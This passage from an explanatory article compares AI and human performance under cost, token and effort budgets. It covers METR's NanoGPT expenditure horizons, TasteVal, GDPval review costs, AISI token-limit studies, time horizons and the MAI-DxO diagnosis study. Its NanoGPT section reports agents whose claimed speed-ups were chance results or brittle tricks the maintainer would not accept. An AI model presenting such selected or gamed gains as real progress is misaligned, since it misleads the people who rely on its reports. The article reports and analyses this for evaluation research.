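METR then started six AI models from the 78th record and gave each up to $10,000 and five days. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.8. Each agent had 32 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and most of the money went to running experiments on them. METR thinks that its setup encouraged wasteful experiments, but that a cheaper setup would not have changed the horizons much.

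Even the weakest agents made progress by their own measurements. But training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tests many versions and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. When METR re-ran the claimed improvements more than 40 times each, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 vanished, leaving both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

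These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, as METR showed by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 makes Opus 4.8's horizon 27 times as large. The largest horizon, $14,400, is more than the run's budget. It is roughly what a person would need to spend to match the agent's whole improvement, so using it as the horizon seems to require assuming that Opus 4.8 would have gained nothing more after its money ran out. METR's broader conclusion holds under all three assumptions, because even the largest horizon is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that had gone into the speedrun.

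The comparison also favors the agents in one respect, because the human figure is based on records that the contest's maintainer had accepted, while the horizons count every agent improvement that held up on re-testing. The maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model once it was very close to the target. Counting only the acceptable share would leave improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5% respectively, or $2,250 and $1,250 of human work at METR's rate.

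In an article about the new measure, The Decoder points out that METR didn't test Opus 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already come out. METR also didn't test people working with AI, although that is how most researchers use it.

### No crossing in TasteVal

Newer models did much better in a test from October 2026. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The human and AI participants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran everyone's experiments, so neither side could gain an advantage from programming skill. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

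Twenty-four experts took part, with experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and its result was their average.

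The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs all 40 GPU-hours to reach a final score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. This is METR's relative cost at a fixed score, measured in GPU-hours instead of dollars. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), the highest of the 20 models.

Opus 5.5's final results were less impressive than its speed. Its final improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was 1.14 times the best expert's (1.01 to 1.31). The multiplier is also an indirect estimate, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the slightly older Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human terms using models they could compare with both.

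An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Most of the human cost was pay, since the median expert worked 67 hours, which the researchers valued at $119 each. On the four tasks for which they plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert at lower cost throughout. The curves never crossed, so the expenditure horizon (the spending level at which they cross) was undefined within the budgets tested.

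Nobody had more than 40 GPU-hours, so people might still overtake the model on a larger budget. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that more computing would put the experts ahead. Newer models also keep improving for longer. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5's attempts got better, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Opus 5.5 also got less money than the experts, whose average cost would have paid for 32 of its attempts.

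The GPU budget leaves out the tokens that a model uses to think, and these affect the result. With the same 40 GPU-hours, Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, which took it from well behind the best experts to slightly ahead of them, though the margins of error are wide. Making it write up to 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment raised its efficiency by perhaps another 38% and cost 53% more. The experts could also think for as long as they liked within their 120 hours. TasteVal therefore gives both sides the same budget for experiments and lets them think freely, which makes sense for a laboratory that is short of GPUs. The $282 does include the thinking tokens, so the cost advantage does not come from leaving them out.

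The human baseline is also uncertain, because an average of only three experts attempted each task. Taking the best of three gives the humans an advantage over a model whose attempts are averaged. But the best of 30 experts would probably have been better, so a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean Opus 5.5 is more than twice as efficient as the best researchers in the field.

Newer models can't fully explain why TasteVal and NanoGPT gave such different results, because Opus 4.8 was in both studies. In TasteVal, its multiplier was 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78), close to the best experts', at around $290 an attempt. On NanoGPT, it fell behind human work after $3,300. The starting points may explain part of the difference. On NanoGPT, people and earlier AI systems had already made 78 rounds of improvements, while TasteVal's participants began new tasks with the easy gains still available.

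TasteVal also gave participants a quick and reliable score for each solution. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse too.

### What a price in dollars leaves out

Converting everything to dollars requires a wage, and the studies chose different ones. METR used $150 an hour, TasteVal used $119, and *GDPval* used the median wage for each occupation. The *GDPval* experts would probably charge more than the median, since they had 14 years of experience on average. The choice of wage matters most when the two sides are close. On NanoGPT, it can make a horizon many times longer or shorter. In TasteVal, a human attempt would still cost over $2,000 at a quarter of the wage, at least seven times as much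 as an attempt by Opus 5.5.

Token prices can change without changing what a model can do. Jaffe and Sherburn cut the cost of the AI researcher's tokens about fivefold in early tests by making better use of stored text, and its performance stayed the same. How much token prices affect the total cost depends on the task. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents ran experiments for four days at a total cost of about $11,800. Their own tokens made up 9% of that, so halving the price of tokens would have saved less than 5%. In TasteVal, 40 GPU-hours cost only $100, so most of the $282 went on tokens.

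Neither price includes the work of checking what an AI has produced. In *GDPval*, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper if nobody checked its work. Now suppose an expert reviews each result and does the task from scratch whenever the model's version is not better than a human's. The expected cost is

M + R + (1 − w)H

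where M, R and w are the model's cost, the review cost and the win rate, as before, and H is the cost of the human doing the task. For GPT-5, M is about $0.76, R is $86, w is 0.39 and H is $361, which gives $307. GPT-5 is then only 1.18 times cheaper than a human working alone. The same calculation with minutes makes it 1.12 times faster.

If the expert instead keeps asking the model to try again, the cost is (M + R)/w, as given earlier. The table shows how many times cheaper each method is than human work.

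| Model | Win rate | Nobody checks | One try, then a human redoes it | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o looks by far the cheapest when nobody checks its work, but it is the only model that costs more than a human when somebody does. Trying a model saves money only if M + R is less than wH, which at these prices requires a win rate above about 24%.

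Some of the calculation's assumptions favor humans. It counts a model's result as unusable whenever a human's was at least as good, even though graders most often called GPT-5's losing results acceptable but subpar. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, which employers often do. Other assumptions favor the models. The calculation omits the cost of serious mistakes, and graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic. The figures for repeated tries also apply one average win rate to every task, although a model may fail at some tasks however often it tries.

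Current models would win more often than these, but the cost of review would still limit the saving. If each result needed an $86 review, even a free model that always won would be only 4.2 times cheaper than a professional. The much larger cost advantage in TasteVal comes from tasks where a program can usually score a solution in under ten minutes.

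## How does a spending limit change an AI's measured ability?

Many tests stop an AI agent once it has used a set number of tokens, even when the people it is compared with had hours to work. This can understate the AI's ability, since it may fail some tasks only because it ran out of tokens.

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, an essay by researchers at METR, uses the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML's author estimates that a person would need a few hours for each problem, which would cost hundreds of dollars. Agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The researchers predict that recent models would do much better, and might solve nearly everything, if they could spend as much as a person would cost.

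### Why the longest tasks fail first

Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour that a task would take a person, and a test stops it at 2.5 million. It fails every task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is. A model that could finish four-hour tasks gets the same score as one that could finish 20-hour tasks. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens would give them different scores, but the stronger model would still seem unable to do tasks longer than ten hours.

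The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how the tokens an agent needs grow with human working time. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a power law:

tokens needed = c · t^α

Here t is the time a skilled person would take, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1, and about 1.62 times as many if α is 0.7.

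The estimate comes from 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. For each one, AISI took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it, so the pattern isn't just a result of agents wasting more tokens on long tasks. But the estimate can't include tasks that no agent solved, and those may need far more tokens. AISI also found a lot of variation around the trend and hasn't tested it in other fields.

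AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Under the power law, a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so the last figure is higher than expected. But very long projects can use that many. In one test AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding a program that would have taken an engineer weeks.

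### When is a score only a lower bound?

To see how much ordinary limits hide, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. They recorded when each run first succeeded and drew a score curve:

S(x) = (1/N) · Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ x)

N is the number of runs, s_i is 1 if run i ever produces a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it produced that answer. The last term is 1 if κ_i is no more than x, and 0 otherwise. If five runs succeed after 0.2, 0.6, 3, 8 and 20 million tokens, the score is 40% with a limit of 1 million tokens and 80% with a limit of 10 million.

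If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the AI could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope there by comparing the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

slope = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If the last doubling raised the score from 60% to 61.5%, the slope is about 5 percentage points. The researchers call growth weak if the slope is below 1. On TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line, all six models still had slopes above 1 at 10 million tokens.

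The benefit of raising the usual limit varied a lot.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
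| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

When the usual limit is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

The table shows small gains on the two software tests because it measures them from the most generous published limits, which were already 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. AISI's summary reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these tests by about 25%, but most of that improvement came below the table's starting points. A software test that stops at 1 million tokens would miss much of what a model can do, while one that stops at 10 million would probably miss little.

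On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Almost none of their runs reached the 10-million-token limit, ending instead because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of runs used up all their tokens when the model wasn't told whether its answers were right. Checking why runs ended is therefore a simple way to tell whether a limit is holding an AI back. McFadyen and colleagues caution that on HealthBench, the models may have lacked medical knowledge, or the AI grader may have failed to recognise better answers.

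These curves also give the AI help it wouldn't always have, because a model could submit up to 999 answers per run and needed only one to be correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer from runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The score is therefore a lower bound for an AI whose correct answers somebody can recognise, but an AI working alone might do worse.

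### Hours as a measure of difficulty

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve, which can be written as

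P(success) = logistic[β · log₂(h/t)]

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. If h is eight hours and β is 0.7, the chance is 80% for tasks of about two hours, so the model's 80% time horizon is two hours.

The human hours measure how hard a task is, not a budget that people and agents share. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents have their own token and time limits, and METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. The time horizon therefore doesn't show whether people or agents would do better with the same money. The expenditure horizon is designed to measure that.

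The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly got harder for the AI as they got longer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

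A token limit can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. AISI estimated 80% time horizons for the best models on its security tasks, and raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The power law suggests that the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, like the limit, if tokens were the models' only constraint. It grew only about 7-fold, so the models must also have failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons.

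The limit also affects how fast AI appears to be improving, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's security horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

### METR's current estimates

METR's published horizons have grown quickly. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing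 tasks.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, or about 6.4 months.

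The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Is the trend a result of higher spending?

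If developers and testers spend more on each new model's attempts, some of the growth in time horizons could come from the extra spending. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that plots each model's 50% time horizon against its spending limit per task.

Ord divides the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. If a model needs a limit of $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon, it costs $10 for each hour of human work. Each model has a *sweet spot*, where this hourly cost is lowest. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending. Ord also marks a *saturation point*, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

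Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes but $120 an hour at two hours, as much as the human engineers on the chart. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in spending partly drives the trend, and that practical uses of AI agents will fall further and further behind it.

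Ord's method assumes that the spending limit is a fair price for a task as long as the horizon. A 2026 reply objects that the limit also has to cover much longer tasks that the model sometimes completes. Suppose a model finishes two-hour tasks for $4 each and some eight-hour tasks for $40 each. With a limit of $4, it fails every eight-hour task, and its fitted horizon is one hour. With a limit of $40, the extra successes raise its horizon to two hours. Ord's method then gives $40 divided by two, or $20 an hour, but the model never spent more than $5 per hour of human work on any task it completed.

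The reply instead looks at tasks that each model completed and that were close in length to the model's 50% horizon. It divides the cost of the AI's tokens by the cost of a person doing the same task. For current models, the typical ratio was roughly 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

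The reply also tests more directly whether higher spending drives the trend, by recalculating the horizons and counting an AI's success only if it cost less than a set fraction of the cost of having a human do the task. The horizon still doubled about every three months whether that fraction was 1/4 or 1/32, as it did with no cap.

I find this convincing evidence that rising costs relative to human labour don't explain the trend. But a cap of one thirty-second of the human price grows with the task, allowing eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. Total spending per task can therefore still rise exponentially, as Ord says it does and as AISI's power law would predict. The dispute is over whether an AI's costs are rising faster than a person's would for the same work. Ord's evidence that they are is weak because it relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, and Ord warns that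 METR had estimated their prices from those of o1, an especially expensive model.

To reach the 3% figure, the reply estimates most costs from token counts, assuming that models read and write equal numbers of tokens. This method roughly matched the recorded costs for the few tasks that had them. The figure also leaves out failed attempts. Including them raised the ratio for some models that reason at length, such as o1 and o3, but made little difference for most others.

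More importantly, the ratio leaves out the cost of checking, which in *GDPval* was about 24% of the price of a professional's work. If checking cost as much here and half of all attempts failed, a usable result would cost (3% + 24%)/0.5, or 54% of the human price. Where a program can check the work, the cost would be closer to 6%.

### Giving the AI enough labour

*Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* argues that testers should give an AI "adequate" labour, which means letting it use tokens until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would.

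Raising the limit doesn't always improve an agent's score, because agents often stop before reaching it, as most did in PaperBench. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one powerful GPU to train a language model to do well on a given test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. That correlation may overstate the benefit of continuing, since an agent that is making progress has more reason to continue.

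PostTrainBench compares AI with people on even less equal terms. Its only human reference is the finished version of each language model, as released by the model's developer. Even an agent that worked for the full ten hours would spend orders of magnitude less on tokens than the developer spent making that version.

On RE-Bench, agents' best score from many runs kept rising as the METR researchers added more runs. They had expected scores to level off, as they usually do within a single long run. An agent can see its score on most RE-Bench tasks while it works, so it can easily pick its best attempt.

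Extra spending helps less when an AI can't check its work. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they weren't. Feedback made no significant difference on TerminalBench, where models can run their programs and see the results.

METR's November update also included work that is hard to check. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With a larger budget, the models could have designed many more evaluations, but METR's staff would still have had to read each one to judge it.

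## How hard did the people in the comparison try?

Poor working conditions can hide part of what people can do, just as a spending limit can hide part of what an AI can do. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of the people whom researchers compare with an AI. It may be low because the people lacked ability, or because they earned little, had no stake in the result, got tired, were new to the software, lacked their usual tools or stopped early.

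Some baselines give people little reason to try hard. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI models can describe data that changes over time, recruited university students as unpaid volunteers. The students answered 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions of each type and couldn't use outside tools. The paper calls this a fair comparison because the models worked under similar conditions. Those conditions control for tool use but not for effort, because an unpaid volunteer may rush the last few questions and a model won't.

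Paying people doesn't necessarily make them try their hardest. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' cognitive abilities, paid $70 to each participant whose submission passed its quality checks, so participants had no financial reason to do better than the checks required. The expert persuaders who competed with AI, by contrast, earned more when they were more persuasive.

### What studies should report

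In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models, using a checklist of recommendations they drew from research on measurement and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance.

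A reporting standard called STREAM builds on their work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it for AI developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its requirements for human baselines include several that concern effort:

| What to report | Needed for |
|---|---|
| Time allowed for the task | minimum credit |
| Resources available, such as internet access | minimum credit |
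| How the researchers motivated people to do well | full credit |
| Time people actually spent on a typical question | full credit |
| Differences between the human test and the AI test | full credit, where they matter |
| Signs of poor motivation or ignored instructions | full credit, where they occurred |

Under the standard, studies should report both the time allowed and the time spent because the two can be very different, as in tutoring. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study in which experts have eight hours but spend 2 to 25 minutes on each question, with an average of 7.5 minutes. The experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

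McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated people can produce an artificially low baseline, which would make a model seem more dangerous than it is. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer that used unpaid, hurried volunteers could get full credit by disclosing this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found noticeable gaps.

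### Physicians without their textbooks

In medicine, much of the argument has been about missing tools. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft preprint, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The participant asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis, and a language model that has the full case file supplies the findings.

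Twenty-one generalist physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 newest cases and got 19.9% right. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. Its most accurate version got 85.5% of all 304 cases right.

Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or other online sources. They had a good reason, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But physicians at work can look things up and ask colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticise the study for taking away these resources, and argue that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

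The instructions may also have discouraged effort. The physicians had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours of work. Each physician saw the cases in their own random order, which spreads any tiredness across the cases but doesn't remove it. They also never learned whether a diagnosis was right, so they couldn't tell if they were stopping too soon.

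The physicians' questions and tests cost an average of $2,963 per case, at estimated American prices, while one version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right for $2,396, so the AI did not win by ordering more tests. Physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate. Some of them may therefore have settled on a diagnosis too early, although better physicians may also think of more useful tests.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that included physicians with access to references. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the 304 cases right, while physicians got 22% right without references and 36% with textbooks and web search. The AI's measured advantage depends on the baseline, since it was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references but 2.3 times as accurate as those with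 them. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate.

The 22% is a better baseline than the preprint's 20% for measuring the effect of references, because it comes from the same study as the 36%. The two baselines are close, which suggests that the cases hadn't become much easier or the physicians much better. On these figures, references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, or a little under a quarter.

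Even that estimate assumes that similar physicians worked on similar cases with and without references, and the paper doesn't report how Microsoft assigned them. Physicians who could look things up may also have spent longer on each case, so some of the 14 points may have come from the extra time. If any found the published case online, the 36% is too high.

More effort probably wouldn't have closed the rest of the gap. The best physician in the preprint got 41% right, and part of that was probably luck. Even if all 21 physicians had been equally good, their scores would have varied by chance, and the highest would be expected to be about a third.

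Choosing different people might matter more. As 박 notes, specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. On cases from American emergency departments, which are more typical of what physicians see, physicians got 47% right and the AI 80%, a gap of 33 points compared with 47 on the hard cases.

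### Timing only the people who succeed

Human effort also affects METR's time horizons, which depend on how long people's successful attempts took. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take seconds, but in only 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST, a set of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours. METR used its researchers' estimates instead of timings for 21 HCAST tasks.

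Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the failures. They would have needed many more attempts to work out how the chance of success grows with time on each task. And many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter, because people who need a long time are more likely to give up. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish a task. The geometric mean of their times is 5.7 hours. If nobody works for more than five hours, only the first two finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 2.8 hours. An AI that completes this task half the time will then seem to have a time horizon of 2.8 hours instead of 5.7.

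This bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Newer models' horizons depend more on those tasks, so Kwa and colleagues warn that they may be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

METR paid people bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, which gave them a reason to stop early. If a solved task paid $200, someone with a 30% chance of solving the current task in four more hours could expect to earn $15 an hour by continuing. Switching to a new task with an 80% chance of success in one hour would raise that to $160 an hour. Kwa and colleagues say the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on.

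Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people, using the same method as for AI. It came out at around 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, so by this measure it was ahead of skilled professionals. The researchers consider the human figure artificially low because of the incentives.

When people give up early, their success rate falls, which makes the AI look better when researchers compare scores. But giving up also removes the slowest attempts from the timings, which makes the AI's time horizon look shorter.

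People take longer on unfamiliar tasks. METR gave contractors some real problems from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR's staff also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If an AI's time horizon is two hours based on contractors' times, it may be only a few minutes based on maintainers' times.

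### When the human baseline includes AI

People can also do better with help from an AI. On RE-Bench, for example, the human experts could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised their scores.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) went further by letting the people in its baseline use the same model they were competing with. Participants build an AI agent for a business, which involves questioning a simulated customer about what it needs, then writing and testing the agent. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone.

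| Job of the agent | People with AI (two attempts) | AI alone (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

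The people averaged 0.58 across the seven tasks and the AI 0.54. The whole difference comes from checking invoices, where the AI's attempts varied widely. On the other six tasks, both averaged 0.51.

This near-tie shows that adding a person to Opus 4.8 made little difference on most tasks, not that people are as good as Opus 4.8 at building agents. If people would have scored 0.30 without help, the AI's lead over them would be 0.24, and this design couldn't detect the gap. To measure it, the researchers would need a third group of people working without AI.

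The two sides also used the model in different software. The AI alone worked in the researchers' own, while the people had Claude Code. When Opus 4.8 worked alone in Claude Code, it used about three times as many tokens per attempt as in the researchers' software. The people had up to four hours. Opus 4.8 was allowed three but typically finished within 15 minutes. Some of what looks like a human contribution may come from better software or more time spent working.

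But the people obtained 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8, and typically went back to the customer more than 20 times. This is the right comparison for a company deciding whether its engineers still add anything to the AI they already use.

People who use AI secretly are a bigger problem, because the researchers then don't know what they have measured. METR recorded participants' screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools.

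### Measuring effort directly

Screen recordings also show how long people worked. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, allowed up to five hours per challenge and asked participants to report their time. It told them that their pay didn't depend on the time they reported, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate. Participants hired through the freelance site Upwork also turned on a time tracker that captured their screens. The weakness of a fixed fee is that people earn the most per hour by submitting an acceptable answer as fast as they can.

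A better scheme would pay for the hours people work, up to a limit, and add a bonus that rises with their score. Participants should not be able to earn more by abandoning a hard task for an easier one. The researchers should also let participants practice with the software beforehand, so that the recorded times don't include learning to use it.

The most direct test of effort is to vary the pay. Researchers could recruit everyone on the same terms and only then randomly offer half of them a much larger bonus for a high score, because advertising the larger bonus might attract more able people. If the larger bonus raises scores, the ordinary baseline was too low, just as an AI's score is too low if it is still rising when the AI reaches its token limit. If scores don't change, low pay is a less likely explanation for the AI's lead, though the bonus may have been too small to matter.

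Testing whether pay affects scores takes far more people than most baselines have. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, researchers would need about 141 people in each group. *AwarenessBench* had three groups of 12. An experiment with 12 people at each level of pay could reliably detect only effects of about 17 points or more.

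## Which budget should be matched, and when should none be?

No study can match every budget, and the right ones to match depend on what the researchers want to claim. People who compare AI with humans usually want to answer one of three questions.

| Question | Design | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if people use the AI as it is? | Match nothing, let both sides work as they normally would, and record what each spends | The AI reasons, argues or teaches better |
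| Does the AI do each unit of work better? | Equalise length, time or attempts | The AI will have no advantage in use |
| Which side gives more for the same cost? | Price everything, including checking, and draw both score curves | The cheaper side is more skilled, or would also win on a different budget |

In the persuasion experiments, the unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters and the throttled AI tied with them. These results don't conflict, because they answer the first and second questions respectively.

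A comparison that matches no budget still needs realistic conditions on both sides. A campaign's staff could paste in prepared answers, which the debaters couldn't do. Laboratory experiments also fix how many people each side reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. An AI that only tied with a canvasser in each conversation could have much more influence overall, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid to chat for about 14 minutes, and many voters wouldn't stay that long.

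### The case for keeping speed and volume

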